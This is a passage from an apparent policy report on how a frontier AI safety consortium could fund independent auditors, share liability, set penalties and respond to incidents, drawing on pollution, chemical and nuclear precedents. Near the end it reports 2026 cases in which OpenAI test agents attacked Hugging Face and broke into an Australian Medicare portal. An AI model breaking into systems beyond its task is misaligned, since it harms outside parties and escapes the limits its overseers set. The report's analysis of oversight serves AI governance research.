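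Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter, a kind of air pollution, but the colleges found that only 41% were. Many auditors had evidently made up readings just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

| | Old rules | New rules |
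|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Particulate readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings that re-checks put just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. This suggests that the improvement came from better incentives rather than better auditors.

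The new rules also reduced pollution. A separate survey, about six months after the last audit visits, found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the rules (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the readings). The dirtiest plants cut their pollution most. They also faced the greatest risk from an honest report, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten plants in the study.

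Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts only together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants still choose their auditors, a central fee won't stop them from looking for lenient ones. If the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, a randomly assigned auditor will still cut corners. Without re-checks, a plant can bribe its auditor. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. This evidence is weaker because every auditor in the scheme became eligible at the same time.

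A simple calculation shows how strong the penalty for a false report has to be. If an auditor saves g by faking a report, a re-check catches it with probability p, and being caught costs it L, then honesty pays when

p × L ≥ g.

The researchers estimated that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant. With a 20% chance of a re-check, getting caught must cost the auditor at least 130,000 rupees, or the fees from about three audits, to cancel out the saving from skimping. The bonus was too small to deter skimping by itself, since the highest and lowest pay differed by 17,500 rupees per audit. Fear of losing future work was probably the other deterrent.

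The same calculation applies to AI evaluators. Suppose an evaluator can save $200,000 by skipping the hardest part of a test. If the consortium re-checks one test in five, the penalty must be at least $1 million to deter this, which could bankrupt a small non-profit. If it re-checks half the tests, $400,000 is enough. A consortium that relies on small evaluators should therefore re-check often and keep penalties moderate.

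The experiment has limits as a model for AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of auditing firms, while frontier AI has a handful of developers and not many more qualified evaluators. Pollution readings are also easier to re-check because there is a standard way to measure pollution. Two competent AI evaluators can test the same model and get different results because one is better at drawing out its abilities. A re-check should repeat the original test on the same version of the model before trying anything new, or the consortium can't tell a dishonest report from a less skilful one.

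### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry tried a scheme with no outside monitors. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged public trust in every chemical company. In 1988 the industry's main US trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents, and reported on their own progress. No outsider checked the reports, and the programme had no explicit penalties for breaking the codes.

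In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used the government's register of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare each plant's emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those expected from a plant of its size and type. Companies with poor records were more likely to join the programme, and after it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. This fits adverse selection, since companies with bad records gain the most from a respectable label that nobody checks.

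King and Lenox's comparison could be misleading if members differed from other companies in ways that also affected pollution. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this with a statistical method that accounts for companies choosing whether to join. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of that decline. The correction relies on assumptions that nobody can fully test, but the result is consistent with King and Lenox's.

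However, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that the same programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of roughly 70%. A likely reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its workers, while neighbours bear most of the harm from air pollution. If AI developers behave similarly, they will follow a shared code most faithfully where it protects their own property, such as their model weights, and monitoring will be most necessary for harms to outsiders, such as those from criminals' misuse of a model.

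From 2005 the association required members to have an outside auditor certify them. The auditor checks whether a company has a proper system for managing safety, health and environmental risks. Certification makes it harder for a company to sign the codes and ignore them, but the company still picks and pays the auditor, and a good management system doesn't guarantee low emissions. The data in both pollution studies end before 2005, so they can't show whether certification helped.

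### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The American nuclear industry built a much stronger scheme. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Its members fund it through dues, but a plant doesn't choose its own inspectors.

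About every two years, a team of Institute staff and engineers and operators borrowed from other companies spends roughly two weeks inspecting each plant. They watch the control room, run simulated emergencies, examine equipment and interview workers. The borrowed staff are good at inspecting because they know which shortcuts are tempting. They also take useful ideas back to their own plants.

The Institute then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). It keeps its ratings and reports from the public, but it has presented the ratings to the industry's chief executives at a joint meeting. An executive with a badly run plant therefore has to face rivals who know that an accident there could shut down their own reactors. A poor rating can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

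The Institute is backed by a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, stations its own inspectors at every plant and can order a shutdown. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that the Institute owes much of its influence to the commission. The clearest case is Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The Institute criticised the plant's management for years, but little changed. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The Institute then told the owner's board of directors that its management had failed, and the company replaced its top executives.

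Reactors became much safer in the following years. In 1985 the average US reactor had about 2.4 events that the commission classed as significant, and by the early 2000s it had fewer than 0.1 a year. But every operator joined the Institute at the start, so there are no non-members to compare with. The commission also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Ownership mattered too. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found that safety did not worsen, and by some measures improved, when electricity markets opened to competition and many reactors changed hands.

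The Institute probably deserves part of the credit, since its inspections cover daily habits that government rules rarely address. Nobody can say how large that part is. Even two layers of monitoring can miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through nearly the full thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. Neither the Institute nor the commission had caught the damage, and the operator had given the commission misleading information about its inspections.

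A safety consortium could copy the nuclear industry's peer inspections fairly easily, but it would lack a public regulator that could shut down a member's operations. Peer inspection also works less well when the peers want each other's secrets. Nuclear operators mostly sell the same product in different regions, so they lose little by showing one another how they work. AI developers would need inspectors from outside the companies, or restricted teams like those for sharing safety information.

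### How deep an AI audit can go

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for AI audits, which tell readers how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system, with its safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Hidden systems and gaps between policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
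| 2, moderate | Months | Important systems in more depth, samples of training records, past incidents and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, including their internal workings, and any process or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records, computer hardware and sites, with surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

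A level 1 auditor largely takes the company's word for anything it can't test. After three weeks of testing, it might report finding no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A level 2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. It can find carelessness and selective reporting, but it still assumes that the company isn't deliberately deceiving it.

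Level 3 requires much less of that trust. Auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and records of computing use help them notice large unreported training runs. Level 4 is meant for cases where even determined cheating must fail, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026, its authors thought level 1 was already possible and level 2 could follow by mid-2026. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which gives them practical knowledge of audits and a stake in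 the demand for them.

Level 2 is a sensible start for a consortium because carelessness is probably more common than fraud. But it is weakest when a developer believes the race is nearly over and it would gain from cheating, so the consortium should prepare for level 3 before needing it. If a level 3 audit costs $4 million a year per member, auditing five members would cost $20 million a year, nearly seven times the Frontier Model Forum's revenue in its 2025 financial year.

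An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model or its filters. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse when they change. Automated checks would monitor the model's behaviour for changes, a new release or serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and auditors would return once or twice a year to examine things that change slowly, such as management. The Irregular incidents showed that a monitor should also examine the test set-up.

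### Who should choose and pay the auditors

Gruetzemacher and colleagues propose that an international consortium, rather than developers, choose who evaluates frontier models. The consortium would certify evaluators for particular kinds of risk and divide each model's tests among several of them according to their strengths. Each evaluator would write a report and recommend approving or rejecting the model. The consortium would issue a limited number of certificates for each kind of risk, so evaluators would have to compete on quality to keep theirs.

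The consortium would also set the price of each test. Fixed prices prevent evaluators from winning work by offering cheap, poor tests, and a higher price can encourage them to test for a neglected danger. But competitors who agree on prices risk breaking competition law. A government could solve this by setting the prices itself.

Developers could belong to this consortium, but members with a conflict of interest might have no vote on decisions and standards. The authors also suggest hiding evaluators' identities from the developers, so that an evaluator could reject a model without risking future work, but they doubt this is realistic in a field where most people know each other. They leave open who would pay for the consortium.

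*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes an AI Assessment Fund run by an independent non-profit. Each developer might pay in 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is about $10 million a year for a company that invests $19 billion and $50 million for one that invests $100 billion. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, move them to a different company after a set period, and give them a protected way to report pressure from a developer.

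The central pool resembles Gujarat's, but the plan has no random re-checks and no bonus for accuracy. A fund could add both at modest cost, but its independence may be harder to secure. Koivula and Tlaie cite the AI Safety Fund as a precedent, but that fund had already lost its outside administrator by the time they published.

A pool also changes whom an auditor depends on. Brundage and colleagues mention that other professions often consider an auditor's independence threatened when one client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor with five equal clients gets 20% from each, so a firm that audits only frontier developers would easily exceed this threshold. With a common fund, no single developer can threaten the auditor's income, but the fund may supply nearly all of it, so developers who control the fund can still act together to punish a strict auditor.

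People who don't work for the developers should therefore control hiring, renewal and dismissal. Brundage and colleagues see promise in payment by insurers or regulators, since an insurer loses money when an auditor underestimates a risk. They recommend no particular model because there is so little evidence. The Gujarat results are a good reason to start with a common fund. The fund could choose the lead auditor at random from qualified auditors with no conflict of interest, and assign specialists where only one or two firms have the necessary skills.

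### What developers have promised

The developers' own safety policies are far from this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and banking. In the revised version, the median score for risk governance, which includes independent oversight, is 20%.

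| Company | Internal audit | External audit | Board committee that oversees risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% or less |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% | 10% or less |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 25% | 90% | 10% or less |

All 12 companies scored zero on one criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic's policy, which scored relatively well, promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company had followed its procedures, so a reviewer could approve every step without judging whether the safeguards worked.

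These scores measure written promises, and a company's practice may be better or worse. A company that adopted the best rule any of its peers had published on each point would score 75% for governance, so stronger promises are possible. The White House Accord has since added a promise to use external auditors, but each company chooses its own auditors.

In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to closer monitoring by outside evaluators embedded in the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. The clearest step since then has been OpenAI's November agreements with four outside evaluators, but these cover particular kinds of testing and research and may not give the evaluators a permanent presence inside the company. As of early December, there is no good evidence that Anthropic has embedded an evaluator since making its promise. It is unclear what an embedded evaluator at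 either company could see, publish or stop.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, employs them itself and moves them after at most seven years. An inspector who is there every day can notice a rushed decision that a visiting auditor would miss, but may also come to see the company's staff as colleagues and give them the benefit of the doubt. An AI evaluator embedded at a developer should therefore have an outside employer, a fixed term that the developer can't cut short, a waiting period before taking a job with the developer, and the right to report serious concerns to someone outside the company.

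### Secrecy and publication

Monitors depend on what people tell them. An engineer is more likely to admit to a near miss if the account won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and the nuclear industry has defended this kind of confidentiality in court. The advocacy group Critical Mass Energy Project asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to release safety reports that INPO had given the commission voluntarily and in confidence. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission could withhold them, partly to protect the government's access to such information.

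But secrecy can protect bad management. In the years before the Peach Bottom shutdown, people living near the plant could not read the Institute's criticism of it. In AI, secrecy would also keep customers and smaller developers from knowing whether a consortium was monitoring its members or only vouching for them.

How much a consortium needs to publish depends on who else can act on the findings. In Gujarat, auditors reported to a regulator that could close a plant, and this was enough to change behaviour. American nuclear operators also face a regulator with that power. AI developers don't, so their consortium has to rely more on publication to change behaviour.

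The consortium can keep the most sensitive material confidential and still let outsiders check the monitoring. Employees' statements, working attack methods and details of unreleased models should stay with the auditors and the few people who need them. The public report should identify the auditor and who chose and paid it, list what the auditor examined and what the company refused to show, and give the auditor's conclusions, including any serious unsolved problems.

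Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, regulators, and a shortened or redacted version to everyone else. A company could remove embarrassing passages and call them sensitive, but an outside reader can limit this. In one case, METR read the full version of a safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

The developer should have a chance to correct factual errors in the auditor's report, and the auditor should hold back details of a dangerous flaw until there is a fix. But the two should agree on the publication date in their contract, before testing begins. A developer that can delay a bad report until after it releases its model gains most of what it would gain by suppressing the report.

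## Liability, dues and penalties that keep members careful

A bad audit report may embarrass a developer without costing it much, especially if the other members pay for most of its accidents. A consortium that shares losses therefore needs rules that make carelessness expensive for the member responsible.

### Losses that members bear themselves

The earlier model of care gives a sense of how strong these rules must be. In that model, a member that bears the whole $800 million cost of a serious failure chooses a care level of 4, which leaves a 5% yearly risk. A member that bears only a share q of its own loss chooses a care level of 4√q. If four members have no shared safeguard but agree to split every loss equally, each bears a quarter of the damage it causes, so care falls to 2 and the yearly risk rises to 10%.

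The agreement leaves all four worse off on average. Each saves $20 million a year on care, but its expected losses rise from $40 million to $80 million.

Insurers limit this problem with a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays before the insurance does. Suppose the member at fault pays half of the loss, and all four members then split the other half equally. The member at fault pays 50% plus a quarter of the remaining 50%, or 62.5%.

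| Rule | Share of its own loss a member bears | Care | Yearly risk | Average yearly cost per member | Its bill for one failure of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 100% | 4 | 5% | $80 million | $800 million |
| Equal split | 25% | 2 | 10% | $100 million | $200 million |
| Half borne first, the rest split | 62.5% | 3.2 | 6.3% | $82 million | $500 million |

The last rule costs each member about $2 million a year more than no sharing. A company that could survive a $500 million bill but not an $800 million one would probably accept the extra cost.

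A percentage works better than a fixed sum when accidents can grow. If each member bore only the first $100 million, a developer whose accident had already cost that much would pay only a quarter of any further damage and have less reason to limit it quickly. Members should also promise not to insure their own share elsewhere, because that would weaken their incentive to be careful.

### Dues that rise with measured risk

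Deductibles penalise a careless member only after a loss, but dues can do so beforehand. Suppose a common fund pays $600 million of each $800 million loss, and each member's dues equal what the fund can expect to pay on its behalf. A member with a 10% annual risk of a loss pays $60 million a year, and one with a 5% risk pays $30 million. Each member also pays the remaining quarter of its own losses, so it bears the full cost of its risk and again chooses a care level of 4.

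Risk-based dues work perfectly only if the consortium can measure risk perfectly. If dues reflect only half of the differences in risk, members choose a care level of 3.2, the same as when they bear half of each loss first. A consortium that measures risk only moderately well can combine both rules.

Accident records are a poor measure of how careful a member is, because serious failures are rare. A member with a 5% yearly risk has a 60% chance of going ten years without a failure, but a member with twice the risk still has a 35% chance. Dues should therefore depend on inspections and tests, such as the yearly attacks with the shared filter switched off, and on how quickly the member installs urgent fixes. Random errors in these measurements do limited harm, since a more careful member still pays less on average. Risks that the measurements miss are a bigger problem, because members will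 work on whatever lowers their dues and may neglect the rest.

### Minimum standards for access to the pool

Checking whether a member has a particular safeguard is easier than pricing the member's overall risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the example of cyber insurers that refuse to cover companies without multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. An AI insurer could likewise demand protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

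The value of membership limits how strict a standard can be. In the earlier model, the best level of care without a filter was 8 when harm to the public was included. At that level, a member spends $80 million a year on care and expects $20 million in losses, for a total of $100 million. A developer outside the consortium would choose a care level of 4, for a total of $80 million. It will join only if membership brings at least $20 million a year in other benefits.

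The emergency team should help any member under attack, even a substandard one, because refusing would harm the public as well as the member. It should send the bill afterward, charging the full cost and a penalty if the member had fallen below the standard. The consortium can still withhold compensation, computing time and votes from a substandard member.

### Shared residual liability

All these rules assume that a developer can pay for the damage it causes. In a catastrophe, the damage could exceed everything the company owns. Such a company, which lawyers call judgment-proof, has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it can pay for, and the victims bear that excess.

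*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes a law under which the other frontier developers would cover any damages that the developer at fault could not pay. It is modeled on US guaranty associations, through which the remaining insurers pay customers' claims when one insurer fails. For example, if an accident caused $100 billion of damage and the developer at fault could pay only $40 billion, five other developers splitting the rest equally would owe $12 billion each.

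This gives the five a strong reason to watch their rival. If the yearly chance of the accident is 1%, each can expect to lose $120 million a year. Halving the chance would save each one $60 million and all five $300 million. But watching is a public good, and a single developer would spend at most $60 million on it, so the five would do better to pay for a joint monitor. Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and outside audits, and by forming a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual could offer basic cover to companies that meet a minimum standard and further cover to those that exceed it.

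The scheme need not make the developer at fault less careful. In Friedman's main version, the others pay nothing until that developer has paid everything it can, so it stands to lose $40 billion with or without the scheme. The scheme therefore puts no extra direct pressure on that developer. Any improvement has to come through its rivals, who must be able to find out what it is doing and influence it.

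Friedman also worries about bankrupting a developer that may be close to a major safety breakthrough, or whose staff and technology might end up with a more reckless owner. To reduce this risk, the law could make the others pay sooner, for instance once the bill passed $20 billion. Each of the five would then owe $16 billion, and the developer at fault would risk only half as much. To restore that developer's incentive to be careful, Friedman suggests treating the others' payments as loans that it must repay over time, and restricting its access to government grants.

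One objection is that the scheme punishes careful companies for someone else's mistake. Friedman answers this by scaling each company's share to its riskiness. If one of the five were half as risky as each of the others, it would owe about $6.7 billion and they would owe about $13.3 billion each. But the proposed measures of riskiness are computing power, revenue from AI and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all three mostly measure size. A large developer with excellent safeguards could therefore pay more than a small careless one, so the formula should include audit results. Friedman's better argument is that the public now pays for the shortfall, even though it has far less influence over a reckless developer than the developer's rivals do.

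The scheme might also deter new companies. If six developers split the $60 billion equally, each would owe $10 billion, which would bankrupt a newcomer worth $5 billion. Friedman's article doesn't discuss newcomers, but a formula based on computing power and revenue would give most of them a small share. The law could also exempt a developer until its models reached a dangerous level of capability.

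Concealment is harder to deal with, and the article does not directly answer it. With $12 billion at stake, each of the five developers would prefer that a court never find out which model caused the disaster. A developer that discovered a rival's flaw might press for a quiet fix instead of warning the public. Trout describes a similar problem in liability insurance, where a company can reduce what it owes by destroying evidence of its negligence, without preventing any harm.

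Strict liability would help because a company would have to pay for harm whether or not it was negligent, so it would gain less by hiding carelessness. It could still hide that its model caused the harm, however. The law or the consortium should make hiding an incident much more expensive than reporting it. A promptly reported incident should not by itself raise the developer's share, but an unrepaired flaw should.

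Friedman concedes that none of this works unless courts regularly hold developers liable. That is far from certain. According to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, California's S.B. 53 requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards but caps financial penalties at $1 million. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, would go much further and make frontier developers strictly liable. A developer that released a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of them for five years. The bill would also cancel contracts that pass a developer's liability on to its customers.

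### How American nuclear insurance works

The US nuclear industry has a working system of shared liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what a nuclear plant's owner would have to pay after an accident and guaranteed victims a source of money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, last revised in July 2025, gives the current sums.

| Source of money | Who pays | Limit |
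|---|---|---|
| Insurance bought in advance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of commercial insurers | $500 million per site |
| Charge after an accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Extra charge if a court finds that claims may exceed the sums above | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |
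| Further relief | Congress decides | No fixed sum |

The advance insurance is cheap. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for it in 2025, and the average site paid $1.5 million. Owners pay the post-accident charge only when the money is needed, but every owner must be able to pay it.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the later charge an industry self-insurance system. It applies equally to every reactor of 100 megawatts or more, however well the owner runs it. After an accident with $10 billion of damage, insurance would pay $500 million and each reactor's owner would owe $100 million, including the owner at fault. For every extra dollar of damage to the public, the owner at fault would pay only about one cent, far less than the quarter of each loss that members bear under an equal split. The charge may give other owners a reason to watch an operator, but it does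 little to make the operator careful. The prospect of losing an expensive reactor, along with government and peer inspections, does much more.

In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout recommends strict but limited liability for AI developers too. Trout argues that a limit need not make them much less careful, because a company can never pay more than it owns. This holds if the limit is close to what the company could pay, but not if a rich developer has a low limit, so a consortium should not copy the nuclear liability limits.

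The insurance paid out quickly after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Insurers had money available by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area, and they advanced living expenses to the evacuated families. They eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, well within the $140 million of insurance then available. No accident has triggered the charge on other reactors, so nobody knows how easily the industry could collect $15 billion.

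Since Three Mile Island, the NRC has also required each site to carry insurance, currently at least $1.06 billion, for stabilising and cleaning up its own reactor. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) sells it. The plant operators own NEIL, so one operator's carelessness can cost all the others money.

American Nuclear Insurers is not a mutual, but it also inspects the plants it insures. Trout reports that the insurer's nuclear engineers regularly visit the plants, and that their findings determine an Engineering Rating Factor, which affects each plant's premium. The premium changes are probably too small to make operators much more careful by themselves. If a poor rating raised the average site's liability premium by 30%, the increase would be $450,000 a year. Inspections are likely to do more good by finding faults than by changing premiums.

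### When insurers make companies safer

Insurance normally makes customers less careful, but an insurer can more than make up for this if it inspects them, sets conditions and pays for safety research. Trout's paper expects this to happen mainly when five conditions hold:

- Companies take too little care without insurance. They may be judgment-proof, overconfident or racing one another.
- The insurance covers rare, very large losses to people who are not customers. Buyers can punish a bad product by leaving, but bystanders cannot.
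- A few companies hold very large policies, so detailed inspections are worth their cost.
- The insurer specialises in the industry, is preferably a mutual, and has little competition. Otherwise rival insurers can benefit from its safety research without paying for it.
- Liability is clear and strict, so preventing harm pays better than arguing in court.

Evidence from pollution insurance fits this pattern. In the studies Trout cites, insurance against frequent, minor pollution did little good and sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks tended to make them safer. Insurers do badly with harms that take decades to appear, such as those from asbestos, and with dangers nobody has thought of.

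Frontier AI meets the first three conditions fairly well, or could with the right policies. Trout wants a law requiring only the leading developers to insure, and only against named catastrophes, for perhaps $2 billion or more each. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover much more than $500 million, so the government could encourage developers to form a mutual insurer and threaten to make the insurance industry create a joint insurer if the developers did not. A weaker law, requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of general cover, would achieve little because insurers would compete on price and exclude the worst risks.

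Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this market but did not fund the research. Trout concedes that developers know far more about their systems than any insurer does. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* makes the same criticism in more detail. Insurers cannot see how their customers use AI or whether the controls those customers promised exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims.

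Trout replies that an insurer can charge more to companies that operate at larger scale, which discourages reckless expansion even if the premium barely reflects the quality of their safeguards. This is a modest benefit. To reward good safeguards, an AI insurer would need results from independent monitors, so insurance is better as a supplement to monitoring than as a replacement.

A mutual insurer could also hold standards down. In negligence cases, courts often compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry. If one insurer covers every leading developer, it may avoid research that would raise normal practice and make all its customers easier to sue. Strict liability removes most of this incentive.

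*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), sketches a scheme in which conventional insurers would cover the first losses, a mutual of frontier developers would cover much of the rest, and the government would step in above that. The paper's contributors include insurers and employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, although not all of them endorse every claim. A $2 billion policy would pay for only 2% of the $100 billion accident in the earlier example. Its main value would be to give an insurer enough at stake to inspect the developer properly.

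### Why expulsion is a weak threat

A consortium can expel a member that breaks its rules, but the threat of expulsion deters only members that need the consortium. The safety standard discussed earlier costs a member $20 million a year more than it would choose to spend alone. A small developer that gets $50 million a year worth of tests, warnings and computing time will meet the standard to avoid expulsion. A leading developer with its own testers and security staff might value the same services at only $10 million, in which case it would be $10 million a year better off outside.

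Expelling a leader also hurts the members that remain. In the earlier example of dues based on revenue, the largest of five members paid $100 million of a $200 million pool. Expelling that member would halve the pool and end the consortium monitors' access to what may be the most dangerous models in the industry. The leader knows this, so it may doubt that the others would expel it.

Suspension is more useful if the member loses its privileges but keeps its duties. For example, a member that refuses to repair a serious flaw could lose its vote after 30 days and its computing time after 60. Monitors would continue to inspect it, and it would still receive urgent warnings.

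Deposits can put pressure even on a member that doesn't need the consortium's services. Each member gives a sum to an outside trustee when it joins and forfeits some or all of it for a serious breach. If a developer could gain $200 million by hiding an incident and monitors would catch it half the time, the deposit must be at least $400 million to deter it. A deposit that backs a promise to report incidents or admit inspectors raises fewer problems under competition law than one that backs a promise to delay a product. But a developer that expects to win the race may be willing to forfeit any deposit it would have agreed to pay.

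A legal mandate can make membership, or something that only members can get, a condition of doing business. Nuclear operators must carry insurance that only NEIL sells, so an operator that lost it could not replace it and would be breaking the NRC's rules. Trout's proposed mandate would similarly bar developers from using captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Without that ban, Google and Microsoft could insure themselves and avoid outside scrutiny. But a mandate to insure achieves little if courts rarely hold developers liable, as a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI points out, because premiums would then not reflect the harm that the companies cause.

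The law can also reward developers for following safety rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers seek voluntary certification from private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a private body could withdraw this protection, and the government could withdraw the body's licence. Even a leading developer might value the protection enough to obey the rules. But the protection would also remove the financial loss that would otherwise make the developer careful about misuse, so preventing misuse would depend almost entirely on the quality of the standards and inspections.

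Requiring membership keeps the pressure on developers without giving up victims' right to sue, so it is the better choice where lawmakers will accept it. An outside body should hear appeals against expulsion, because the leading members could otherwise use it to shut down a competitor. The consortium would still need its smaller penalties, because banning a major developer from the market would disrupt every business that relies on its models, and officials might hesitate to do that over anything less than a disaster.

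## How fast a consortium can decide

Dues, deposits and penalties take months to have an effect, but a serious incident can end within a weekend. A consortium can help in time only if its members quickly notice the problem, tell the right people and agree on a response.

An incident usually passes through six steps. Someone detects a problem, notifies the people affected, and verifies what happened. Someone with authority then decides what to do, others act on the decision, and someone reviews the incident for lessons. The order can vary. For example, a company may verify the facts before it notifies anyone, which leaves the victim exposed in the meantime.

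### Two incidents from 2026

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is one of the best-documented cases. In another, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 27 June: first alert at OpenAI. 19 July: the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents | By 12 August, in OpenAI's review of past tests |
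| Notify | 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack. 20 July: OpenAI tells Hugging Face of its likely role | 10 September: OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal |
| Verify | 20 July: the two companies compare evidence | 14–15 September: the agency confirms the weakness |
| Decide | 20 July: OpenAI stops the tests involved | 15 September: executives agree to close the portal |
| Act | 20–29 July: OpenAI shuts down the models in stages | 15 September, 6 p.m.: the portal goes offline |
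| Review | 26 August: OpenAI and outside researchers publish reports | 23 November: the government releases its emails and messages |

OpenAI had two chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. After the alert on 27 June, the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The company opened a security incident on 5 July but resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

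The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. But when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer. The two companies connected their investigations on 20 July, and OpenAI told the public a day later.

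Even after OpenAI decided to act, stopping everything took time. It reported that most of the affected models had been shut down by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, and found one more version running on 29 July.

In the Medicare case, the longest delays came before the government knew anything. Up to 55 days passed before OpenAI recorded the break-in, and another 29 before it sent the email. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

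The email then went to a public inbox that the agency, Services Australia, checked once a day. Staff saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived and began checking the claim after the weekend. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on the released documents, adds that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September. The portal stayed online for 89 days after the break-in.

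### Which delays a consortium could have shortened

A consortium could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email by requiring members to warn a victim within 48 hours. The email would then have gone out by about 14 August. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before sending it. He said the company had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

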